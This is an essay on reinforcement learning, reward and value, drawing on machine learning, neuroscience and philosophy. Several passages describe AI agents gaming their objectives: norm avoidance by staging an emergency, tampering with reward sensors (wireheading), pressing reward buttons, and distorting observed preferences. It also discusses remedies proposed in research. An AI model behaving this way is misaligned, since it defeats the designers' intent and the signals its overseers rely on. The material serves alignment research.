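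Suppose one judge finds one part of an action moral and two neutral, while another finds one part moral and two immoral. Their scores are 1 and 1/3, so the learner receives the average, 2/3. It would receive the same average if both judges had found two parts moral and one immoral. People can inspect and revise the rules that produced the score, but the average doesn't show the learner that one judge objected more strongly than the other.

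AJAR, a related framework, has judges that reason with arguments, some of which attack others. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), it also converts the verdict into a number and combines it with the reward for the agent's main task. The judges decide what was acceptable. The learned estimates only predict which actions will satisfy the judges, though this is useful because an action can look harmless and lead to trouble much later.

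Norm-guided reinforcement learning separates compliance with norms from the main task. A reasoner checks labels on the states an agent visits, determines whether the agent has violated a norm, and passes the result to the learner, which prioritises compliance over its other reward. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO system builds on this work and on AJAR. Its advisers account for exceptions to norms and for further facts that cancel those exceptions.

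Alcaraz also found a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms. If a car may break the speed limit in an emergency, a learner rewarded for arriving sooner might create an emergency so that it can speed while complying with the rule as written. The reasoner can represent why the exception exists, but a learner that only receives reports of violations has no incentive to respect that purpose.

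Other researchers build reasons into how the agent chooses. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes an agent with default rules and an order of priority among them. Each rule links a morally relevant fact, such as a person in danger, to a kind of action that the fact favours. The rules filter out impermissible actions, and the agent uses reinforcement learning to choose among the rest, so a large enough reward can no longer outweigh an obligation.

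*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes how an agent could learn such rules from a moral judge, who may be a human. In one example, an agent has a reason not to push people off a bridge and a reason to hurry to pull someone out of the water. It has no priority between the two reasons, so it picks one at random and acts on the first. The judge tells it which obligation it violated and which fact grounded that obligation. From then on, the agent prioritizes the rescue whenever the two reasons conflict.

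This feedback includes both the requirement and the reason for it, which a reward leaves out. But the correction changes the agent's rules, while the policy learned from reward only determines how the agent carries out the rescue. The new priority may also be too general. The agent would now put one person in shallow water ahead of several people on a high bridge, unless the judge supplies another rule that distinguishes the cases.

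## Does reward define what an agent values, or is it evidence about it?

Suppose a care robot receives a reward of +1 whenever a sensor registers that a patient has taken her medicine. The robot might value the reward itself. It might value the patient's health and treat the reward as evidence of it. Or training might just have given it a disposition to hand out pills. The reward function is the same in all three cases, and the robot's behaviour could also be the same for a long time.

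Another possibility is that an agent's values lie in neither its reward nor its value estimates. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that identifying values with either is incomplete. In a talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) explains why it is hard to identify a person's values with reward, a problem he calls the puzzle of reward. Reward has to be simple enough for a brain to generate innately, because it updates the brain's estimates. But it is also supposed to be what a person ultimately tries to achieve, and people try to achieve things as sophisticated as proving a theorem.

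### Reward as the thing pursued

On the textbook reading, reward both defines what an agent values and provides evidence about it. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha takes Sutton's hypothesis to mean that the goal of maximising reward drives everything an artificial agent does. Abel and colleagues list the hypothesis among the dogmas of their field. In its favour, the mathematical definition of an optimal policy includes no other aim, and one can often predict what a well-trained agent will do by working out which policy earns the most reward. De Font-Reaulx calls the biological version nativism, the view that food, sex and bodily harm trigger reward signals innately, and that a $20 bill appeals to people only because it predicts such signals.

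The main difficulty is wireheading, in which an agent produces the reward signal directly instead of the outcomes it was meant to track. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win. A more intelligent one might realise that it can alter its sensors so that they always report 1, which is the better plan if it pursues reward. A program that ranked states of the board would have no reason to do this, since a false report doesn't change who won. Everitt and Hutter compare the programs' choice to the philosopher Robert Nozick's offer of a machine that provides delightful delusions for life, which only the reward maximiser would accept.

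De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism would make pressing a reward button the best possible life and reduce love and science to means to innate rewards. Yet people regard even compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem and can resist it on reflection. A nativist can reply that drug addicts do pursue reward this way, and that everyone else abstains because they expect to feel worse later. That doesn't explain why someone would refuse Nozick's experience machine, which has no unpleasant aftermath.

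### Getting closer to a goal

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield propose that reward is progress towards a goal. They start from bodily needs. An animal's brain represents its current state and a desired state, or setpoint, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces the distance between them.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from its setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units, and its reward is the amount by which it reduces that distance. A unit of water reduces the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food would reduce it to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The animal should therefore drink first. These rewards are calculated from the animal's own deficits, so nothing outside the animal has to assign a value to water.

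Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth. This would explain why people work so hard at goals that bring no innate reward, like climbing a mountain. It also fits a study of taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when staying out would have paid well. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice evened up the numbers, not how many animals there were. But participants earned more by keeping the numbers balanced, so they may have wanted balance only for the money.

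Some behaviour doesn't fit this account. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some choices.

It is harder to explain where the goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this. They suggest that simple needs may lead to more complex goals, and that friends and advertising play a part, but they admit that they don't know how goals arise. De Font-Reaulx adds that acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like learning, which would itself need an objective.

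The formula also takes the setpoint as given, which is a problem for moral goals because a person can reduce the distance by moving the setpoint. Someone who falls 8 units short of her idea of a decent person could get a reward of 5 by lowering that idea by 5. Unless something else counts against the easier goal, she would be wireheading, since she gets the reward without becoming more decent.

### Reward that only shapes

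In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is generally not what trained agents aim at. On his view, reward strengthens whatever in the agent led to it, and the agent need never think about reward. Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts a can in the bin. The robot's decisions have all been responses to cans, so training strengthens its dispositions towards cans. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will use the dispositions it already has to decide whether to press it. Pressing the button doesn't put any cans in the bin, and might train the robot to neglect them.

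His best argument is based on how such training works. When a procedure adjusts a policy directly, reward is part of the rule for adjusting it, and the trained policy can run without receiving reward again. Selecting for a result also doesn't guarantee an agent that seeks that result. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but many people use contraception.

The writer Gwern, replying to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program that plans by computing the expected reward of each course of action would prefer pressing the reward button to putting cans in the bin as soon as its model of the world included the button. Systems with a critic fall in between. *Reward Function Design* points out that they generally judge elaborate plans by learned value estimates, not by the true reward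 function, and the two differ in situations unlike those in training. A critic that has only learned about cans may rate pressing the button poorly, though a single press would start to change that. If a system already understands what reward is when training begins, training can also strengthen its thoughts about reward.

So we cannot infer an agent's aims from its reward function, but we also should not assume that it never aims at reward. If reward only shapes an agent, training can change how it acts but cannot show it that it was mistaken about what is worth doing.

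### A sign of something hidden

People talk as though they can be mistaken about their own values. Someone may say that she thought she wanted to be a lawyer, but tried it and found it dull. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), take remarks like this as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish learning about something from learning in which behaviour merely adapts, and propose that reward is the evidence from which people learn about their values.

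De Font-Reaulx defends a similar position, which he calls evidentialism. He argues that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value" (or "true reward"), which the mind estimates and tries to obtain. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is of the distance, not the light. Philosophers had already compared desire to perception. McCormack (2023) discusses perceptualism, the view that to desire something is to have it appear good in some respect, much as a wall appears white.

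The comparison helps explain how reasoning can change what people want. If you want a doughnut, then read that it contains 600 calories and want it less, you have received no new reward, but you have learned something relevant to how good the doughnut is.

De Font-Reaulx sets out the idea as a decision process with a hidden parameter, θ. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the step yields an amount of basic value u_θ(s, a, s′), which depends on θ and which the agent cannot observe. It receives only an observation o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ. The agent gives each possible θ a probability and revises these by Bayes' rule:

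new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability of o if θ is correct

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the new probabilities are scaled so that they still add up to 1. A value estimate is an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent might give probability 0.25 to a hypothesis on which an option would bring a long-run total of 10, and 0.75 to one on which it would bring 2. Its estimate is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The textbook reading is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value.

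Few brains, presumably, apply Bayes' rule to every mouthful. But de Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary TD learning can still succeed if it uses the observation in place of the reward. It is sufficient that

average of o, given s, a and s′ = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true setting. Under the usual conditions for TD learning, the estimates then converge on the correct totals. Single signals may be wrong as long as the errors cancel out. If a bowl of lentils has a basic value of 2 and produces signals of 1 and 3 equally often, the learner will settle on 2.

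It fails when the errors are all in the same direction. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the hidden quantity is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of −1 but always produces a signal of 6. The estimate will rise to 6 and stay there, however many doughnuts the learner eats. The TD error, which is the learner's only measure of accuracy, will shrink to zero even though the estimate is wrong.

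The abstract of de Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, claims that standard algorithms reach the same answers as Bayesian ones even when reward is treated as evidence about value. This shows that evidentialism is compatible with TD learning, but not that a TD learner represents anything beyond its signals, because the learner does the same arithmetic and reaches the same estimates whether or not a hidden quantity exists. To find out whether the learner represents such a quantity, we would have to see how it responds to a signal it has reason to distrust.

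### Ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell give an example of treating reward as evidence about values. Someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Next she hears that they are very healthy. She already cares about health, so her opinion rises again without any new reward signal. Finally, she reflects that she automatically recoils from putting insects in her mouth, so her disgust may reveal little about whether she really values escamoles.

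We can put illustrative numbers on the last step. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that the food is good by her own values. She thinks she would feel disgust with probability 0.3 if it were good, and 0.9 if it were not. When she feels disgust, the probability that the food is good becomes

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

Now suppose she realises that insects would disgust her with probability 0.9 whether or not they are good food. Her belief then stays where it began, at 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Statisticians call this explaining away, because a known cause accounts for the evidence. If she is only half convinced that the reaction is automatic, the probability of disgust at good food is midway between 0.3 and 0.9, at 0.6, and her belief comes to 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. This is closer to Wentworth and Lorell's story, in which the eater only partly recovers her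 good opinion.

A plain TD learner cannot discount a reward signal because of its source. If the thought of larvae brings a signal of −5, the learner lowers its value estimate, whatever produced the signal. To discount the signal, an agent needs a model of where its rewards come from. An engineer could test for this difference between the two kinds of machine.

However, the second 0.9 comes from the eater's existing belief that her aversion to insects has nothing to do with what she values, not from the disgust itself. Another person might decide that her disgust reflects a sincere objection to eating hundreds of animals, and that her enjoyment of the taste is the automatic reaction. Both would be following Bayes' rule. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) proves more generally that no way of choosing is safe without some assumption about how the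 observed reward relates to the true one. In its example, a robot receives a lot of reward while it stands in the shower. The robot might suspect that this reward is spurious and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward could be the spurious one and the shower reward correct.

### Tampering with the evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence about what it values would not wirehead, because manufacturing its own reward would mean deliberately misleading itself. A manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which stops fooling people once they know how it works. Everitt and Hutter had already designed an agent that learns from reward as evidence, and found that this is not enough to prevent wireheading.

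In Everitt and Hutter's model, a principal, such as a chess judge, knows the true worth of each outcome and sends an honest reward, but the agent sees only what its sensor reports. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral outcome is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and also tamper with its sensor so that it reports 1. Because the agent assumes that sensor reports are accurate, it predicts that a report of 1 after a loss will make it certain that losing is good. It therefore rates this plan at 1, above the neutral outcome. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always ranks its actions in the same order as an ordinary reward maximiser.

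Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if it predicts each reward report with the probability implied by its current beliefs about the true value of outcomes. Tampering makes a report of 1 certain, but those beliefs give it a probability of 1/3, so the agent may not tamper. Losing without tampering is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome. In their analogy, seeing milk in the fridge should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not, and neither should holding a picture of milk before your eyes. In a small simulation, the ordinary agent always picked a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and designers still have to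 supply suitable starting beliefs.

Everitt and Hutter mention another solution, giving the agent an accurate model of how its sensor can mislead it. They expect this would work but fear it would be too hard to specify in most cases. De Font-Reaulx's rational agent already has such a model. A person who takes a drug usually knows she has taken it, but a machine would need designers to tell it which signals to distrust, or some independent way to find out.

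### What would the hidden quantity be?

If reward is evidence, we need an account of what it is evidence of. De Font-Reaulx answers that it is evidence of basic value, which is whatever quantity in the mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's estimates of holiness can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy.

Wentworth and Lorell address the same question in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* with the example of a computer-generated video of a strange object, a "squirgle". No squirgle exists outside the video, but viewers can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The squirgle counts as a thing to the extent that assuming there is one makes the images simpler to describe. Similarly, they argue, people have values to the extent that assuming one consistent set of values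 makes the reward signals in their brains simpler to describe. A person can attribute a drug rush to interference with her reward signals, just as viewers assume the television is faulty if half the screen turns blue.

Byrnes objected in the comments that some drug users say the drug is awesome. On his account, people disown an urge, as a smoker trying to quit does, because the idea of themselves pursuing it has negative valence, not because they have discovered which signals are genuine. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that users who embrace the drug have misread the evidence. That answer requires the simplest description of the signals to support it, and for a lifelong addict it might not. They acknowledge that whether anyone's rewards can be described so neatly is an empirical question.

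The medicine robot is a harder case. By the compactness test, its rewards have a very short description, "+1 whenever the sensor fires". "The patient took her medicine, except when the sensor was faulty" is longer and predicts the rewards less well unless it also lists the faults. By de Font-Reaulx's test, expected reward regulates the robot's behaviour. On both criteria the hidden quantity is the reward signal, so the evidential reading becomes the same as the textbook one. A more complicated agent with several conflicting sources of reward might be different, but training by TD learning alone does not give an agent anything for its rewards to be evidence of.

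Designers can base an agent's goal on something outside the agent. De Font-Reaulx cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, as a parallel. In this setup, a person and a robot both aim to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot learns about it by watching her. If she goes to the coffee machine every morning, the robot should conclude that it would be good for her to have coffee, not start wanting coffee for itself. While it is unsure what the reward function is, the robot also has a reason to avoid actions it cannot undo.

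The hidden parameter has the same mathematical role as in de Font-Reaulx's model, but it describes what another person wants rather than something in the agent's own mind. The robot can therefore be wrong about it even if no sensor ever registers the mistake. Its evidence is that person's actions, not a reward signal. Tampering remains a danger, however, and Everitt and Hutter note that robots that learn from people's behaviour may also have an incentive to distort what they observe, so that it suggests preferences that are easier to satisfy.

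### Does evidence get from "is" to "ought"?

Wentworth and Lorell say that reward bridges Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" because it gives people evidence about their values. But by a person's values they mean a structure in her mind. If she says that escamoles, which are ant larvae, fit her values, she is making a descriptive claim, and disgust can be evidence against it. To conclude that she ought to eat them, she also has to assume that she ought to do what fits her values. Most people would accept that assumption for choices about food, but it is much less plausible for someone whose rewards are best described by a consistent taste for humiliating people.

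If "good" in the calculation does carry an "ought", the assumption is in the probabilities instead. Someone who says she is three times as likely to feel disgust at bad food as at good food has already assumed something about how her reactions relate to what is good. She can use Bayes' rule to work out what follows from that assumption, but not to decide whether to accept it.

De Font-Reaulx says that evidentialism does not commit him to the existence of real value, and that it leaves open whether anything in the world makes value estimates accurate. In his dissertation, however, he suggests that evolution has tuned people to interpret certain signals in a way that steers them towards what is substantively good for them. If so, reward would be evidence of their good, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. To check that evidence, we would still need another way to know what is good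 for people, just as doctors had to know about fevers before they could rely on thermometers.

Under evidentialism, an agent can make a mistake that the TD rule leaves out. It can predict every reward signal correctly and still be wrong about what the signals are evidence of, and it may be able to discover this. But it keeps trying to estimate the same thing, and whether an agent could reject that target is a separate question. For example, Kurt can discover that a pilgrimage was less holy than it felt, but nothing in his estimates will lead him to ask whether holiness is worth pursuing.

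## How do changing value estimates change an agent's deliberation?

When Kurt changes his mind about a pilgrimage, his estimates change but the thing he is estimating stays the same. Something similar is often true of machines that learn from reward. If an agent ranks its options by its value estimates, those estimates are its deliberative standard, so the standard changes a little whenever the agent learns. The training target used to correct the estimates may not change at all.

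Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between X and Y, and each choice brings a single reward and has no later effects. The agent estimates the value of X at 4 and Y at 5, so it chooses Y, which yields a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for Y becomes 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3, so the agent chooses X next. It has reversed its ranking of the two options after one poor result, although the reward function is the same as before.

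A diner does much the same when she has a bad meal at her favourite restaurant and goes elsewhere the following week. We would normally say that she learned something about the restaurant, not that her taste in food changed. We can tell the two apart by asking whether she would have ranked the restaurants in the new order all along if she had known their food. Likewise, if Y has always yielded 1, an agent that knew this would have preferred X from the start, so the agent has only gained information. But if Y yields 9 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is 5, the first ranking was correct, and the new one is worse even by the rewards the agent learns from.

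An agent's ranking can also change because its reward function, bodily state or goals change, or because it starts to divide up its options differently.

### Verdicts that go out of date

Suppose Y always yields 1, so the agent settles on X, and Y's reward then rises to 6. A planner with an up-to-date model compares 6 with 4 and switches to Y at once. A model-free agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate still values Y at 3, so it takes X and receives the 4 it expected. Its TD error is zero and it never tries Y again, so it never corrects its outdated ranking of X above Y.

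Designers usually prevent this by making the agent explore. Under a common rule that Aronowitz describes, the agent usually takes the option with the highest estimate but occasionally picks at random. If it picks at random with probability 0.1 and there are two options, it will try Y about once in every twenty choices. The first try raises the estimate for Y from 3 to 4.5, which is above the estimate for X. The agent has to act against its verdict to discover that the verdict is out of date. A person might do this because she suspects that things have changed, whereas the agent does it by chance.

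The planner's advantage depends on up-to-date information about what each outcome is worth. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* notes that the planner has to learn these values separately. If it cannot find out that Y now yields 6, it will calculate from the old value and stay with X too.

Mice sometimes behave like the model-free agent. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, researchers used lithium chloride, which makes mice ill, to put them off one of two rewards. They then trained the mice for five more days without the drug. All the mice still licked that reward less than the other. The mice with less training also pressed the lever for it less, but those with extended training kept pressing regardless of the reward's value to them. The mice with extended training may have been relying on an outdated value estimate, but a learned policy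 of pressing, with no estimate behind it, would produce the same behaviour.

A model-free learner responds in the same way to a correction and to a change in the reward function. Its estimate for Y falls from 5 to 3 if Y was never worth more than 1, and also if the designers have just cut Y's reward from 5 to 1. In the second case, the agent's earlier verdict was right under the old rewards, and perfect knowledge of those rewards would not have led to the new ranking. Someone who knows the history of the reward function can tell the two cases apart, but the agent stores only its current estimate of 3.

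Some changes to the reward function, such as doubling every reward, leave the best policy the same. Other changes can make an agent inconsistent for a while. Suppose the agent that makes coffee every morning stops receiving reward for drinking it. Its value estimate falls first for the full cup, then for the grinder, and last for the cupboard where the beans are. In the meantime, the agent may keep fetching beans for coffee that it no longer ranks highly.

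### Thirsty rats and sugar water

Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so its value to an animal changes several times a day. In a classic series of experiments, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied whether rats take such changes into account. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes one experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action brought food pellets and the other brought sugar water. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and gave them the lever and chain again. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* adds that neither action brought a reward any longer, so the rats could not learn anything new during the test.

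Thirsty rats did not favour sugar water, clearly the better choice for them, unless they had previously drunk it while thirsty. An animal has to consume something in a given bodily state to learn how good it is in that state, and only then does it adjust how hard it works to get it. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. *Animal emotion* reports a similar result from 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for unfamiliar foods when they were not hungry did not press more when they were hungry, unless they had already tried one of the foods while hungry. Byrnes says that his children get grumpy rather than hungry when they miss a meal, and are shocked by how much they were craving the first bite.

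In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan discusses an experiment in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions in a row to get a food pellet. When the researchers later tested them on a full stomach, the rats performed the first action as often as hungry rats did but the second much less often. After they had eaten some of the pellets while full, they were also less willing to perform the first action.

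Whether thirst changes the rats' target or only their situation depends partly on how we describe the rats. Dayan points out that the state a learner responds to could include the body's needs. Then the reward function has always given more for sugar water when a rat is thirsty than when it is hungry, and a thirsty rat is just learning about a state it has never been in. If the state leaves out the body's needs, the reward function changed when the rat became thirsty.

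On either description, thirst does not show that the rat's earlier ranking was wrong. A hungry rat that already knew what drinking sugar water is like when thirsty could still have preferred pellets while hungry. Thirst changes which ranking is correct, and the rat then has to drink the sugar water to learn the new ranking.

### Wanting what was always disgusting

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats can sometimes become attracted to a cue they had learned to avoid, before tasting the drink it signals again. They worked with 12 rats that had never been short of salt. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats quickly learned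 to back away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 such pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. Essentially all the rats went to it the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Until then, the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever partly regained its power to repel them, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

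A stored value estimate cannot explain this. The lever had always led to something unpleasant, so its estimate should have been negative, and TD learning could have begun to raise it only after the rats tasted the salt and found it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the saltiness itself and reassessed how attractive it was in their new condition.

It is not obvious why these rats could do this when the thirsty ones couldn't. Burton and Balleine think that responses to a cue, such as approaching a lever that announces food, are directly connected to the brain's systems for hunger and thirst, whereas actions an animal takes to get something depend on how the animal felt when it last consumed that thing. Byrnes suspects that timing matters more. The salt had arrived the moment the lever retracted, but a rat that wanted sugar water had to press, walk to the dispenser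 and open a flap. He thinks innate circuits respond to what the brain expects to happen to the body in the next few seconds, while planning further ahead relies on learned valence.

The two-action experiment fits both explanations, because the second action was closer to the food and may also have been more like a response to a cue. But according to Dayan, with enough training the first action also becomes directly sensitive to whether the rat is full. The food is no closer than before, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. (The mice that kept pressing may have been different because they had gone off one food, not lost their appetite.)

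Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that Zhang and colleagues published in 2009 in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, the attraction of a cue is

learned worth + log κ

where κ (kappa) reflects the current state of the body and brain. Normally κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a learned worth of −2 stays at −2. If a lack of sodium raised κ to 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6, the lever would rise to 2.6 without any new experience. The same increase would have made the third lever attractive too, which did not happen, so κ has to apply specifically to salt.

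Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, build this specificity in from the start. Their learner keeps a separate value estimate for each type of reward, learns each by TD, and adds them up according to its current needs:

total estimate = need for food × food estimate + need for water × water estimate

Suppose pellets have a food estimate of 6 and a water estimate of 0, while sugar water has estimates of 3 and 5. The learner weights each estimate by its current need. If it is only hungry, its needs for food and water are 1 and 0, so pellets score 6 and sugar water scores 3. If it is only thirsty, pellets score 0 and sugar water scores 5. The learner now compares the options by a different standard, even though its stored estimates are the same. In the case of the salt lever, the need for salt would have to change from negative to positive.

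Millidge and colleagues have a little evidence that brains track the values of different rewards separately. They reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded most to signs of banana and others to signs of juice, though they call this test preliminary. Their model explains the salt experiment well, but it also predicts that rats will favour sugar water as soon as they become thirsty. The rats in Dickinson and Balleine's experiments did not, so their actions probably depended on something else.

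Salt was bad for the salt-starved rats before and good for them now, so both of their evaluations were appropriate. One could say that their real goal, staying healthy, never changed, just as someone who carries an umbrella only when it rains always wants to stay dry. This is harder to say about people who give up a goal. A student who decides not to become a doctor may stop ranking chemistry classes above band practice without having been wrong about what studying chemistry leads to. Her decision might serve some deeper goal, but it doesn't have to, and she may keep waking up early for chemistry for a while after making it.

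### Meat or dairy?

All these changes concern how much an agent expects from a given set of options. Aronowitz argues that what an agent values also depends on how it divides up the possibilities, which she calls its state space. A learner can have value estimates only for the states and actions it distinguishes, so drawing new distinctions can lead it to different decisions about the same world.

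Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely followed the religious law. She later became an atheist and now sees no reason to keep meat and dairy apart. Yet she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch, and she still counts her days from sunset.

The question Masha asks might change her choice even if her ratings of the dishes stay the same. Suppose she has had four dishes equally often and would rate spicy meat at 9, mild meat at 1, and spicy and mild dairy at 6 each. If she asks "meat or dairy?" and compares the averages, dairy scores 6 and meat 5, so she chooses dairy and gets a lunch she rates at 6. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy scores 7.5 and mild 3.5, so she chooses spicy and can then pick the meat dish she rates at 9.

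One might reply that Masha's old question only reflects what she used to value. Aronowitz grants that a state space can merely reflect an agent's goals. Suppose engineers build machines to work in hedge mazes. A machine that has to find its way out needs little more than a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges must also represent their height. We could guess each machine's job from its map, but the engineers chose the map to suit the job, so the map adds nothing to what the machine values.

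People's state spaces have other sources. In a study Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when somebody changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. Aronowitz argues that personal history can leave similar traces, because memories are often slow to change. These divisions don't come from current rewards and can't be predicted from them, so she concludes that they are part of what a person values. She limits this claim to agents with restricted time and memory, and says she knows of no study testing whether people's past values survive in this way.

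The French speakers are a problem for this argument. Their way of dividing events has an intelligible source and doesn't come from their current rewards, but nobody would say that they care more than Germans about people turning corners. Someone who has moved from London to Paris may convert prices into pounds for years without valuing pounds. Masha's question about lunch could be the same kind of habit. It would help to know whether she feels uneasy when she forgets to ask it.

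Aronowitz has a stronger argument in the case of Hamza, who always chooses whatever he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double panes, and ends up with glass that birds fly into. He knows that visibly coated glass is much safer, but it doesn't occur to him to ask about coatings. We would call this an oversight if it happened once, but if he never sorted his options by what matters to birds, we might reasonably doubt how much he cared about them, because caring about something involves noticing what affects it.

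This affects what Masha and Hamza could do about the mismatch. If values lie only in reward, Masha has an outdated way of planning lunch and should replace it. On Aronowitz's view, she is ambivalent, and could resolve this by either dropping the question or taking the old rule seriously again. Aronowitz also imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's way of talking about them and starts to plan with birds in mind. She thinks Zaid now has a reason to start caring about birds, because consistent values are better, though she isn't sure others will find this intuitive. If she is right, a new set of categories can give someone a reason to change what she judges good.

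### Changing the estimates by thinking

An agent's value estimates can change even when it receives no reward and learns no new facts. In Byrnes's example, a woman is deciding whether to go to the gym. Her New Year's resolution appeals to her, but the loud, cold room puts her off, and her attention may switch back and forth within a second or so. Byrnes expects TD learning to treat each thought as a step towards the next, so the resolution should become a little less appealing and the noise a little less unpleasant.

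Suppose the thought of the resolution starts with a valence of +5 and the thought of the noise with −5, the step size is 0.1, and we ignore discounting over such a short time. Each switch between the thoughts then reduces the difference in their valences by a tenth. When she goes from the resolution to the noise, the valence of the resolution changes by 0.1 × (−5 − 5) = −1, from 5 to 4. When she returns to the resolution, the valence of the noise changes by 0.1 × (4 + 5) = 0.9, from −5 to −4.1.

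This is partly reasonable, because both thoughts are about the same visit to the gym and ought to agree if each is supposed to indicate whether to go. Somebody who thinks only of her resolution leaves out the noise. Once the two thoughts have come closer together, the first partly reflects the noise, and to that extent she is making better use of information she already had.

But with these numbers, the value that the valences approach depends on which thought came first. If she thought of the resolution first, they approach −0.26, and she stays at home. If she thought of the noise first, they approach +0.26, and she goes. In both cases she knows the same facts about the gym and has the same innate drives, so the order of her thoughts determines whether she goes. AlphaGo's value network avoids this particular problem because it does not learn during play. The program revises its rating of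 a move as it searches further ahead, but the network gives the same estimate for a given position however often the program returns to it.

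## Can an agent find fault with the standard it was trained on?

The woman deciding about the gym can change her valences by thinking, but she could never conclude this way that her innate drives were the wrong thing to learn from. People seem able to reach such conclusions. A man raised to admire toughness may later decide that it was never worth admiring. Whether a reinforcement learner can similarly find fault with its reward function affects whether it can make normative judgements. It also affects whether we can blame it, because we usually excuse people who could not have seen that they were doing wrong.

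### The agent that gets cheese

In his May 2026 talk, Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner is truly morally responsible for what it does, so praise, blame and punishment are not appropriate for it. His example is an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. Suppose cheese brings a reward of 10 and grapes 0. The agent may get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will go for the cheese every time. The argument then replaces cheese and grapes with bad and good outcomes:

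1. A designer or biology fixes an agent's reward function before the agent learns anything.
2. An agent that acts knowingly (with accurate value estimates) and competently (without mistakes) can choose only what its reward function favours.
3. The agent cannot revise its reward function by learning, because that function determines what counts as success in learning.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function can neither knowingly and competently do good nor learn to aim at it.
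5. An agent in that position is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada presents step 5 as an intuition. If people are reinforcement learners, his conclusion applies to them too.

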